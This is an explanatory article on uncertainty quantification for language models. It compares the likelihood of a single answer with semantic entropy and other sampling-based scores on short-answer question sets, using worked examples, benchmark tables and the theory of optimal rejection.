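# Why answer likelihood matches semantic and sampling-based uncertainty scores on short answers

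## How a model's answer gets an uncertainty score

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and it will usually give a fluent answer to a factual question whether or not the answer is right. Uncertainty quantification assigns each answer a number that is meant to be high for wrong answers and low for right ones. The number comes from the model alone, so nobody has to look the fact up. A system can then decline to answer when the number is high, or hand the question to a person.

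Researchers score a model's uncertainty about an answer in two main ways. One uses the probability that the model gave to the answer it wrote. The other puts the same question to the model about ten times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning, which takes more compute. On questions with short answers, the first score has repeatedly done about as well as semantic entropy, the best-known score of the second kind, even though it leaves out nearly everything else the model might have written.

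### From tokens to the probability of an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, typically three or four characters long (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the question and what it has written so far. It adds one of those tokens to the end of the text, then repeats the process until it adds a token that marks the end of the answer.

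Write $x$ for the question and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ for an answer of $L$ tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

The answer likelihood, $P(y \mid x)$, is usually converted to an uncertainty score by taking its negative logarithm, $-\log P(y \mid x)$, which is zero for an answer the model was certain to write and grows as the answer becomes less probable.

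Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of France?" and can answer in only three ways: "Paris" with probability 0.60, "Paris, France" with 0.25 and "Lyon" with 0.15 (the numbers are invented). At the first position, the model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.85 and "Lyon" 0.15. After "Paris", it assigns the end marker 0.706 and a comma 0.294. The answer "Paris" therefore has likelihood 0.85 × 0.706 = 0.60. If "France" and the end marker are certain after the comma, "Paris, France" has likelihood 0.85 × 0.294 = 0.25.

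A real model has far more than three possible answers. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) note in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that modern vocabularies hold well over a hundred thousand tokens, which allows more than $10^{20}$ strings of four tokens. The likelihood of one particular string is easy to compute, but computing the whole distribution over strings is infeasible. Most of the differences between the scores come from how they avoid computing it.

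A decoding method chooses the token at each step. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it always produces the same answer, here "Paris". Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so ten answers to the example question might be "Paris" six times, "Paris, France" three times and "Lyon" once.

Sampling usually uses a temperature $\tau$, which raises every token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the first-token probabilities 0.85 and 0.15 become 0.97 and 0.03, so "Lyon" rarely appears in the samples. Researchers have not agreed on a setting. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and cut off the least likely tokens. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), who introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*, got their best results at 0.5.

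### Scores from a single answer

The maximum sequence probability, or MSP, is the probability of the model's most likely answer:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_y P(y \mid x)$$

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues define the uncertainty score as $1 - P(y \mid x)$, where $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to answer $y$ given question $x$. Aichberger and colleagues use the negative logarithm of that probability, which ranks questions in the same order. LM-Polygraph is an open-source package that implements about thirty uncertainty scores.

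Finding the true maximum would mean searching all the strings, so in practice people take the greedy answer and use its likelihood:

$$-\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \max_{y_l} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely string. If the first token it picks has probability 0.6 and the best continuation has probability 0.5, the greedy answer has likelihood 0.30. Another first token with probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9 would give a likelihood of 0.36. Aichberger and colleagues simulated small artificial distributions, where they could compute the true maximum, and found that the greedy value was usually accurate. In the Paris example, the greedy answer is the most likely string. MSP is 0.60, and its negative natural logarithm is 0.51.

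Likelihood falls with length. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give an answer a likelihood of 0.35, whereas two such tokens give 0.81, although no single token was any less probable in the longer answer. Perplexity divides the length out:

$$\text{Perplexity}(y) = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{L} \log P(y \mid x)\right\}$$

Both of those answers have perplexity 1.11. If the end marker counts as a token, perplexity is 1.29 for "Paris" and 1.41 for "Paris, France", so their perplexities are much closer than their likelihoods of 0.60 and 0.25. It is an open question whether dividing by length is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues do it, but concede that it has some empirical success and little theoretical justification.

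### Scores from several sampled answers

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over answer strings. It is low when one string takes nearly all the probability and high when many strings share it:

$$\text{PE}(x) = -\sum_y P(y \mid x) \log P(y \mid x)$$

For the three strings this is 0.94 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). Since nobody can sum over every string a real model might write, researchers draw $M$ answers and average their negative log-likelihoods:

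$$\text{PE}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log P(y^{(m)} \mid x)$$

The ten draws above (six, three and one) give 0.91. Aichberger and colleagues point out that MSP belongs to the same family. The negative logarithm of MSP is the min-entropy of the distribution, which never exceeds the predictive entropy. Here the min-entropy is 0.51 and the predictive entropy is 0.94.

Predictive entropy treats "Paris" and "Paris, France" as different answers, even though they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning before computing an entropy. Kuhn and colleagues put the first sampled answer in its own group, then compare each later answer with one member of each existing group. The comparison uses an entailment model, which is a language model that predicts whether one statement follows from another. Each answer is paired with the question, because "Paris" alone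 is not a statement. If the two answers follow from each other, the new answer joins the group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one. To test the grouping, Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 pairs by hand for each of two question sets. The entailment model matched their labels about 93% of the time on one set and 95% on the other.

The probability of a meaning $c$ is the total probability of the strings that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings:

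$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

In the example, "Paris" and "Paris, France" merge into one group with probability 0.85, "Lyon" stays at 0.15, and the semantic entropy is 0.42 nats. The remaining half a nat of string entropy was uncertainty about wording.

Published estimators of this quantity differ, which matters a little when comparing numbers across papers. Farquhar and colleagues add up the probabilities of the strings in each group, rescale the totals to sum to one, and apply the entropy formula. With plain likelihoods, this gives 0.42 once all three strings have appeared in the samples. LM-Polygraph weights the negative log-probability of each group by its share of the samples, which gives 0.34 on the ten draws. The formula printed by Kuhn and colleagues is a plain average of the negative log-probabilities over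 the groups. If each group counts once, that average is 1.03 on the example, far from the entropy. It estimates the entropy only if each group counts once for every sampled answer in it, which makes it the same as the LM-Polygraph version.

Farquhar and colleagues also propose a variant that ignores the likelihoods and uses only how often each meaning came up (they call it discrete semantic entropy; frequency-only is more descriptive). With $M_c$ of the $M$ samples in group $c$:

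$$\text{SE}_{\text{freq}}(x) = -\sum_c \frac{M_c}{M} \log \frac{M_c}{M}$$

Nine answers meaning Paris and one meaning Lyon give a score of 0.33 nats. Two "Lyon" answers out of ten would give 0.50. There is about a 20% chance that ten samples contain no "Lyon", which would give a score of zero. The score approaches 0.42 as the number of samples grows. This variant needs only text, so it works with commercial services that do not expose token probabilities.

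Consistency scores need only text too, and skip the entropy. They measure directly how far the sampled answers agree, either with one another or with the answer the model actually gave. The degree-matrix score in LM-Polygraph is a typical one. It fills a table with the similarity $S_{ij}$ of every pair of the $K$ sampled answers, from 0 to 1, and subtracts the average entry from one:

$$U_{\text{Deg}}(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} S_{ij}$$

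If the similarities come from an ideal entailment model, which gives 1 for the same meaning and 0 for a different one, the uncertainty of the ten draws is 0.18. Similarity can also be measured by word overlap, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the pair. "Paris" and "Paris, France" then score 0.5 instead of 1, and the uncertainty rises to 0.36 because differences in wording now count. Kuhn and colleagues used a related score, lexical similarity, as a baseline. It measures the longest sequence of words that two answers share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and averages this measure over all pairs.

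A question's entropy is the same whichever answer the model gives, but a likelihood depends on the answer. If the model had replied "Lyon", the semantic entropy would still be 0.42, but the likelihood of the reply would have been 0.15 instead of 0.60. Some consistency scores also depend on the answer. For example, the share of samples that agree is 0.9 for "Paris" and 0.1 for "Lyon".

### What each score costs

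The model already computes token probabilities when it writes an answer, so the only extra work for MSP and perplexity is adding up the logarithms of those probabilities. Every other score here needs the sampled answers as well as the answer that goes to the user. The usual number of samples is ten. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to twenty and saw no significant gain beyond ten.

Grouping the answers by meaning then requires the entailment model. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so checking both directions takes at most 90 calls. The actual number is smaller because each new answer is compared with only one member of each group. In the example, grouping takes 18 calls, or 34 if "Lyon" comes first, assuming the search stops at the first match. A degree matrix needs all 90 calls because it compares every pair.

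| Score | Value in the example | Extra generations | Entailment calls | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Perplexity | 1.29 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Predictive entropy | 0.94 nats | 10 | 0 | yes |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 nats | 10 | 18 to 34 (at most 90) | yes |
| Semantic entropy, frequency-only | 0.33 nats on the ten draws | 10 | 18 to 34 (at most 90) | no |
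| Degree matrix, entailment | 0.18 on the ten draws | 10 | 90 | no |
| Degree matrix, word overlap | 0.36 on the ten draws | 10 | 0 | no |

Generating the answers takes most of the compute. Kuhn and colleagues compared answers with a 1.5-billion-parameter entailment model, while their main model had up to 30 billion parameters. They estimated that one comparison took less time than generating one token with the main model. This depends on the entailment model being small, though. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5, a general-purpose chat model, to compare answers.

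### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

To compare scores, researchers run a model on a set of questions with known answers, mark each of its answers right or wrong, and ask how well the score separates the two. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half:

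$$\text{AUROC} = P(U_{\text{wrong}} > U_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(U_{\text{wrong}} = U_{\text{right}})$$

AUROC is 0.5 for random uncertainty scores and 1 when every wrong answer has a higher score than every right one. If a model gets three questions right, with uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and two wrong, with scores of 0.3 and 0.9, there are six pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right ones, and the wrong answer at 0.3 scores higher than only the one at 0.1, so AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

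AUROC needs a yes-or-no verdict on every answer. When the measure of quality is a matter of degree, such as word overlap with a reference answer, somebody has to choose a cut-off, and Vashurin and colleagues complain that the choice has been quite arbitrary and makes results hard to compare between papers. They prefer the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which works with graded quality. The idea is to throw away the most uncertain answers one after another and watch the average quality of the remainder. Plotting that average against the share thrown away gives a curve, and PRR compares the area under it with the areas for random rejection and for an oracle that always discards the worst answer first:

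$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

On the same five questions, accuracy starts at 0.60. Removing answers one at a time, most uncertain first, changes it to 0.75, 0.67, 0.50 and finally 1, for an average of 0.70 including the starting value. The oracle's accuracies are 0.60, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 0.87, and random rejection stays at 0.60 on average. PRR is therefore about 0.38. A score no better than chance has a PRR of 0, one that matches the oracle has a PRR of 1, and one that discards correct answers first has a negative PRR. The same ranking can have an AUROC of 0.67 and a PRR of 0.38, so numbers on the two scales are not comparable.

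AUROC and PRR measure only how well a score ranks answers. Calibration is a separate property. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives probability 0.7. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to one batch of answers and gets 60% of them right, and gives 0.5 to another batch and gets 20% right. It is badly overconfident on both, but this doesn't lower its AUROC or PRR because the batches are in the right order. Scores can be recalibrated afterwards to give users a percentage. Vashurin and colleagues fit an order-preserving curve from raw score to expected quality on held-out questions, and the scores rank answers about as well after the conversion as before.

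Kuhn and colleagues argue that calibration is the wrong test for free-text answers because the model assigns probabilities to strings, while correctness depends on meaning. In the Paris example, a model perfectly calibrated over meanings would be right 85% of the time on questions like this one, but its MSP would be 0.60. The entropies are not probabilities, so calibration does not apply to them unless someone converts them to probabilities. For these reasons, most comparisons between likelihood and the sampling scores use ranking.

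### The question sets

These comparisons often use the same four question sets. Vashurin and colleagues used three of them (TriviaQA, CoQA and MMLU) and found that the reference answers averaged three to four tokens.

- TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, which the model usually has to answer from memory.
- Natural Questions consists of real queries to Google Search. Most work on uncertainty uses NQ-Open, a version limited to questions that have an answer without a source text.
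- CoQA consists of questions from a conversation about a passage, which the model normally has in front of it. This makes it easier: the largest model that Kuhn and colleagues tested got 82% right on CoQA and 51% on TriviaQA.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions across many subjects, so the model only has to pick one of the listed options.

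## What the comparisons on short answers found

Semantic entropy is known for its results on question answering. Kuhn and colleagues reported in 2023 that it ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the entropy baselines they tried, and Farquhar and colleagues reported a similar result in 2024. Neither paper seems to compare it with the likelihood of a single answer, so neither result shows that semantic entropy is better than that likelihood. Aichberger and colleagues list both among seven studies that left single-answer scores out of their baselines. Some other researchers did include one, but they used only perplexity and did not specify how they had produced the answer.

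The omission matters because predictive entropy, the usual baseline, is easier to beat than likelihood. When Aichberger and colleagues compared all of these scores on short answers, likelihood beat predictive entropy in all twelve test settings, by 0.018 to 0.066 AUROC. Semantic entropy beat predictive entropy in seven settings and trailed it by less than 0.01 in the other five. A paper can therefore show a real gain over predictive entropy and still leave open whether ten samples and an entailment model were worth the extra computation.

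### Two direct comparisons

Two studies measured likelihood and semantic entropy on the same short answers.

Aichberger and colleagues tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion. Base versions are trained only to continue text, and instruction-tuned versions are trained further to follow requests. Llama is a transformer, which looks back over the whole text at every step, while Falcon Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a compressed running summary. The models answered more than 3,000 questions from TriviaQA, more than 3,600 from NQ-Open and just over 300 from SVAMP, a set of elementary arithmetic word problems.

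The answer to be judged was always the greedy one. Its negative log-likelihood, which takes little compute, was compared with five scores computed from ten samples: predictive entropy and semantic entropy, each with and without dividing likelihoods by length, and frequency-only semantic entropy. For each question set, the researchers tried temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on held-out questions and kept the best one. This gave the sampling scores some advantage, since the likelihood of a greedy answer has nothing to tune. The researchers marked answers in two ways. In the first, an answer was right if its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, exceeded 0.5. In the second, the 70-billion-parameter Llama judged whether it was right.

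In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) proposed new consistency scores. MSP and semantic entropy were both baselines, so they had no reason to favour either. Aichberger's group was proposing the likelihood score, so its numbers call for more caution. Fadeeva's group tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B on questions from six sets: 2,000 each from TriviaQA, CoQA and HotpotQA, 1,490 from Web Questions, and 1,668 from two multiple-choice sets, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. HotpotQA supplies two passages to read, while Web Questions and TriviaQA require the model to answer from memory. Answers were limited to 20 tokens, and the sampling scores again used ten samples. The researchers graded answers with AlignScore, a trained model that rates how well an answer agrees with the reference, and reported PRR.

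### How large the gap is

The first table gives Aichberger and colleagues' AUROC results on short answers, averaged over the three question sets. A difference of 0.01 means that the better score orders one more pair in a hundred correctly. The last column gives the highest of the five sampling scores in each row, which slightly favors sampling because the best score is chosen after the results are known.

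| Model | Marking | Likelihood | Semantic entropy | Best sampling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | word overlap | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.804 |
| | judge | 0.726 | 0.690 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruction-tuned | word overlap | 0.838 | 0.805 | 0.814 |
| | judge | 0.722 | 0.704 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 70B base | word overlap | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.803 |
| | judge | 0.723 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
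| Llama 3.1 70B instruction-tuned | word overlap | 0.792 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| | judge | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.709 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B base | word overlap | 0.843 | 0.809 | 0.828 |
| | judge | 0.728 | 0.701 | 0.716 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B instruction-tuned | word overlap | 0.838 | 0.797 | 0.829 |
| | judge | 0.719 | 0.689 | 0.711 |

Likelihood beats the best sampling score in ten of the twelve rows, by 0.001 to 0.024, and loses both rows for the large instruction-tuned Llama, by 0.007 and 0.010. Its average lead is about 0.009. Against plain semantic entropy, the average lead is about 0.025, and likelihood is behind in only one row. Most of these differences are too small to mean much individually. The lead over the best sampling score was significant at the 5% level in three of the twelve rows, all of them graded by word overlap.

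They also measured accuracy after discarding the 20% of answers with the highest uncertainty, which is closer to what someone running a system would care about. They added another version of the Llama judge for this test, making eighteen short-answer settings. Likelihood gave the highest accuracy in fifteen, by at most 1.5 percentage points, and was 0.4 points behind in the other three. On the 70B instruction-tuned model, it was ahead under two of the three ways of marking answers. The loss on that model is therefore not very robust, and the smaller wins on the other models aren't either.

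Fadeeva and colleagues' results were less favourable to likelihood, though the scores were still close. Each cell of the next table gives the PRR of MSP, then that of semantic entropy.

| Model | TriviaQA | Web Questions | CoQA | Average of all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B base | 0.659 / 0.622 | 0.521 / 0.505 | 0.312 / 0.301 | 0.471 / 0.401 |
| Gemma 3 4B instruction-tuned | 0.442 / 0.449 | 0.425 / 0.415 | 0.162 / 0.166 | 0.292 / 0.293 |
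| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.517 / 0.538 | 0.414 / 0.409 | 0.310 / 0.330 | 0.410 / 0.414 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruction-tuned | 0.524 / 0.591 | 0.357 / 0.381 | 0.327 / 0.335 | 0.344 / 0.376 |
| Qwen 3 8B base | 0.617 / 0.549 | 0.449 / 0.411 | 0.267 / 0.247 | 0.376 / 0.319 |
| Qwen 3 8B instruction-tuned | 0.564 / 0.597 | 0.353 / 0.404 | 0.215 / 0.214 | 0.289 / 0.299 |

Averaged over the six sets, MSP leads on two models (by 0.070 and 0.057 in PRR) and semantic entropy leads on four (by 0.001 to 0.032). The published error margins on these averages range from about 0.02 to 0.07, and only MSP's 0.070 lead on the Gemma base model is clearly larger than its margins. For that model the paper also reports AUROC, which is 0.763 for MSP and 0.736 for semantic entropy. The 0.070 lead in PRR therefore corresponds to a 0.027 lead in AUROC, about the same as the average lead over plain semantic entropy in the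 first table.

Averaged over the six models, MSP and semantic entropy have nearly the same scores. MSP averages 0.554 on TriviaQA and semantic entropy 0.558. On Web Questions the averages are 0.420 and 0.421, and on CoQA both are 0.266. Individual models differ from these averages by several hundredths in both directions.

Semantic entropy performs about as well as other established sampling scores. Fadeeva and colleagues tested four others, including lexical similarity, and these four scores average between 0.33 and 0.36 over the six models, compared with 0.35 for semantic entropy and 0.36 for MSP. Some newer consistency scores, which compare the samples with the answer actually given, do better than all of these, and the simplest reaches 0.42.

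Vashurin and colleagues' LM-Polygraph benchmark covers eleven datasets in question answering, translation, summarisation and fact-checking. They note that maximum sequence probability (MSP) discards much of the information in the model's probabilities, which in theory could hurt its performance. But they write that scores of this kind, which need little compute, are often on par with scores that need far more.

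The evidence suggests that likelihood and semantic entropy perform about equally well on short answers, with neither better in general. Likelihood did better overall in one study and had mixed results in the other, and most of the differences are small enough that a different choice of model or questions could reverse them.

### How the result changes with the questions

The results averaged in the first table vary considerably between question sets. Likelihood beat the best of the five sampling scores in eleven of the twelve settings on TriviaQA and in eight on SVAMP. On NQ-Open it was ahead in four, level in one and behind in seven. Its largest lead was 0.031, on NQ-Open with the 70B base model, and its largest deficit was 0.049, on SVAMP with the 70B instruction-tuned model. Both are much larger than any gap in the averages. SVAMP has about a tenth as many questions as each of the other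 two sets but counts equally in the average, so some of this variation must be noise.

Part of the difference comes from which sampling score likelihood is compared with. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy with length-normalised likelihoods was the best sampling score in ten of twelve settings, and the frequency-only variant was never the best. On NQ-Open, the frequency-only variant was the best in eleven settings. Plain semantic entropy did badly there, and likelihood beat it in eleven settings, once by 0.103. So the strength of semantic entropy as a baseline on NQ-Open depends on which estimator a paper uses, and picking the best sampling score requires knowing in advance which variant suits the questions. Likelihood does about as well as the best variant on both datasets without that choice.

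Fadeeva and colleagues found something similar on HotpotQA. With the Gemma base model, MSP reached a PRR of 0.274 and semantic entropy only 0.140, the biggest gap for that model on any dataset. With the Qwen base model, semantic entropy did better, at 0.173 against 0.111 for MSP. Both methods performed poorly here, so chance could more easily affect which one came out ahead. Excluding the multiple-choice datasets also reduces MSP's average lead, from 0.057 to 0.016 on Qwen and from 0.070 to 0.050 on Gemma.

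### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The results in the second study seem to depend on instruction tuning. Semantic entropy was at least marginally ahead on all three instruction-tuned models, while MSP was well ahead on two base models and 0.004 behind on the third. Most people use instruction-tuned models, so a real disadvantage for MSP there would matter more than its lead on two base models.

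Likelihood's loss on the 70B instruction-tuned Llama fits this pattern, but the results on the other instruction-tuned models in that study do not. On the 8B instruction-tuned Llama, likelihood beat every sampling score, by 0.024 under word overlap and 0.013 under the judge. On the instruction-tuned Falcon Mamba, it won by a little under 0.01.

Both studies tested the 8B instruction-tuned Llama on TriviaQA, which allows a more direct comparison, but their results disagree. Aichberger and colleagues found that likelihood beat semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.809 against 0.790 by word overlap and 0.716 against 0.708 by the judge. Fadeeva and colleagues found that it did worse, with a PRR of 0.524 against 0.591, the largest deficit for any single question set in their results table.

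The two set-ups differ in the prompt, the sampling temperature, the estimator of semantic entropy, the marking of answers and the summary measure. Neither paper varies these one at a time on this model, so the results don't show which one reverses the sign of the gap. The conflict does show that ordinary choices in running the experiment can change the gap by about as much as its own size. That is a reason to distrust a claimed advantage of a few hundredths for either score when it comes from a single set-up.

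### When the answer does not come from greedy decoding

In the comparisons so far, the model generated its answers by greedy decoding. When Fadeeva and colleagues repeated their comparison with answers from beam search, likelihood lost more clearly than in any other comparison in either study.

Beam search keeps several partial answers alive at each step instead of one. With a beam of ten, the model extends all ten partial answers, keeps the ten most probable results, and goes on until they are complete. The top answer at the end is usually at least as probable as the greedy one, so its likelihood ought to be a better approximation of the true MSP. Scoring that answer gave these PRR values, averaged over the six question sets:

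| Model | MSP | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B base | 0.400 | 0.397 |
| Gemma 3 4B instruction-tuned | 0.213 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.399 | 0.345 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruction-tuned | 0.174 | 0.286 |
| Qwen 3 8B base | 0.390 | 0.299 |
| Qwen 3 8B instruction-tuned | 0.090 | 0.250 |

MSP performs well on the base models but poorly on the instruction-tuned ones, where semantic entropy leads by 0.107 to 0.160. On the instruction-tuned Qwen, MSP drops from 0.289 with greedy answers to 0.090, which is not much better than discarding answers at random. Perplexity drops even further on that model, from 0.276 to 0.009, so length alone is unlikely to explain the drops, and the paper gives no reason for them.

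Aichberger and colleagues saw no such collapse with five-beam search. The likelihood of the top answer beat the best sampling score in nine of their twelve short-answer settings, tied in one and lost two by 0.006 or less. On the 8B instruction-tuned Llama, where the other study measured MSP at 0.174, likelihood led by 0.026 and 0.016 AUROC. The beams were narrower and the prompts different, but neither difference seems enough to explain such a large gap. According to Fadeeva and colleagues, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe also reported in 2025 that sequence probability sometimes does worse with beam search than with greedy decoding. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the match between likelihood and semantic entropy is better supported for greedy answers than for answers from a wide beam, at least with instruction-tuned models.

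Beam search can also supply the alternative answers for semantic entropy, in place of random samples. Fadeeva and colleagues tried this with the Gemma base model, scoring greedy answers and weighting each candidate by its probability. The average PRR of semantic entropy rose from 0.401 to 0.472, nearly the same as MSP's 0.471. Semantic entropy scored higher than MSP on all four datasets that are not multiple-choice, by 0.004 on HotpotQA, 0.026 on TriviaQA, 0.053 on CoQA and 0.093 on Web Questions.

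This could mean that poor samples had held semantic entropy back, but the paper's formulas suggest another possible explanation. The formula printed for the beam version is a proper entropy, but the one for the ordinary version is a plain average over the groups, like the formula in Kuhn and colleagues. With nine answers for Paris and one for Lyon, the plain average is 1.20. With five of each it is 0.69, which would make the evenly split question look *less* uncertain than the lopsided one. A score with that defect would be easy to improve on. The code probably did not behave like the printed formula, because the study's baselines came from LM-Polygraph, which weights the groups by size. If the code did follow that formula, the study's figures for ordinary semantic entropy are too low and MSP did less well by comparison than it seems.

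### Closed models and larger models

Both direct comparisons used only open-weight models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. Likelihood can also be computed for some commercial models, because their services return the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens.

Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) tested several closed models for their systematic review, *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, which they were still revising in July 2026. Their likelihood score is an average over the answer's tokens, so it is closer to perplexity than to MSP. On TriviaQA it reached an AUROC of 0.789 for GPT-4 and 0.765 for GPT-4o. On Natural Questions it reached 0.670 for GPT-4o. These scores are in roughly the same range as those for the open models above, though differences in marking rule out a closer comparison. The experiments did not include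 semantic entropy, so they don't show whether it works better than likelihood on closed models.

The same review's results for small models are much worse, and they show how much AUROC depends on how a study is run. The 8B instruction-tuned Llama had an AUROC of 0.532 on TriviaQA, barely above guessing, while Aichberger and colleagues reported 0.716 and 0.809 for likelihood. The review's measure of answer quality is BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference and was designed for machine translation. The model's answers averaged a BLEU of 0.041 on TriviaQA, yet Fadeeva and colleagues found the same model right on 69% of their TriviaQA questions. BLEU evidently missed many right answers, and a score cannot rank answers well against wrong labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, likelihood's AUROC ranged from 0.408 for GPT-4o, which is worse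 than guessing, to 0.833 for GPT-4. A gap this large between two similar models is more likely to come from the test than from the models.

The newest model in the review is GPT-5.2, for which Abbasli and colleagues report no likelihood results. They asked it to state its confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", and converted the replies to numbers, which gave an AUROC of 0.595 on TriviaQA and 0.648 on Natural Questions. GPT-4o's likelihoods scored higher on both datasets, but the model and the scoring method both differ, so this doesn't show whether stated confidence is worse than likelihood. GPT-4o's stated confidence, given after a written chain of reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.543 on TriviaQA, against 0.765 for the likelihood of a direct answer.

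Model size may itself affect how well a method works. Vashurin and colleagues cite earlier work in which asking models of 70 billion parameters or more whether their own answers were true beat MSP on a variety of tasks, with one extra pass. The same method was close to useless on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models that Fadeeva and colleagues tested, with average PRRs between −0.114 and 0.110.

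## Why the top answer's probability suits questions with one right answer

If a question has exactly one right answer and the model's probabilities are accurate, the likelihood of an answer is its chance of being right. That chance doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among other answers. Semantic entropy uses much more of the model's distribution than likelihood does, but on these questions the extra information may not help.

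### The best possible ranking

An answer's likelihood equals its chance of being right if each question has one right answer, the model can write each answer in only one way, and the model is strictly calibrated. Strict calibration means that among all the questions to which the model gives the same distribution over answers, each answer is right as often as its probability implies. An answer with likelihood 0.60 then has a 60% chance of being right, even if it isn't the model's most likely answer.

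Ranking answers by that chance is the best that any score computed from the distribution can do. Take two questions, A and B, whose answers have chances $r_A > r_B$ of being right. The pair affects AUROC only when one answer is right and the other is wrong. If the two outcomes are independent,

$$P(\text{only A right}) - P(\text{only B right}) = r_A(1 - r_B) - r_B(1 - r_A) = r_A - r_B > 0$$

If answer A has a 0.8 chance of being right and answer B has a 0.6 chance, a score does best to treat A as more certain. Only A is right 32% of the time, and only B is right 12% of the time. A score that treats B as more certain would order the pair correctly in the 12% of cases and wrongly in the 32%. The same comparison applies to every pair, so on average no score can order more pairs correctly than one that ranks answers by their chance of being right.

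PRR leads to the same conclusion. After some answers are rejected, the expected accuracy of the rest is the average of their chances of being right. Rejecting the answers least likely to be right first keeps that average as high as possible at every step.

This result holds on average, so another score can still come out ahead by luck on a few hundred questions. The best ranking can also be fairly poor. Suppose a calibrated model gives its answer probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half. It gets 70% of them right, and its likelihood has an AUROC of 0.74. No score computed from the same distributions can beat that, because the model's probabilities don't separate right answers from wrong ones within each half. An AUROC between 0.7 and 0.8, typical of the comparisons on short answers, therefore doesn't prove that a better score exists.

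### Chow's rule and the classifier baseline

The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1957) sought an optimal system for machines that read characters, and treated recognition as statistical inference with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. His *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting uncertain cases and relates the error rate to the rejection rate under that rule.

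If an error costs 1, a rejection costs $c$ and a right answer costs nothing, the expected cost of giving the most likely answer is $1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)$. The system should therefore answer when

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) > 1 - c$$

and reject otherwise. This is Chow's rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a general form for cases in which some mistakes cost more than others: pick the label with the lowest expected loss, and reject if even that loss exceeds the cost of rejecting. Chow's rule is still the reference point for newer methods. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) takes it as the optimal form of rejection and shows that a rejector built on a ratio of probability densities can reproduce its decisions at any cost.

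The rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a rejection cost of 0.2. The system answers if the probability is above 0.8, so it answers at both 0.88 and 0.96. AUROC and PRR cover all thresholds, so they depend on the order of the probabilities but not on their exact values.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested the same score on neural network classifiers. A classifier turns its raw outputs into probabilities with the softmax function. They used the largest of these, which they called the maximum softmax probability, to predict whether the classifier was right. When every possible answer is a single token, this is the same as maximum sequence probability. The next table gives some of their results.

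| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Average top probability on wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
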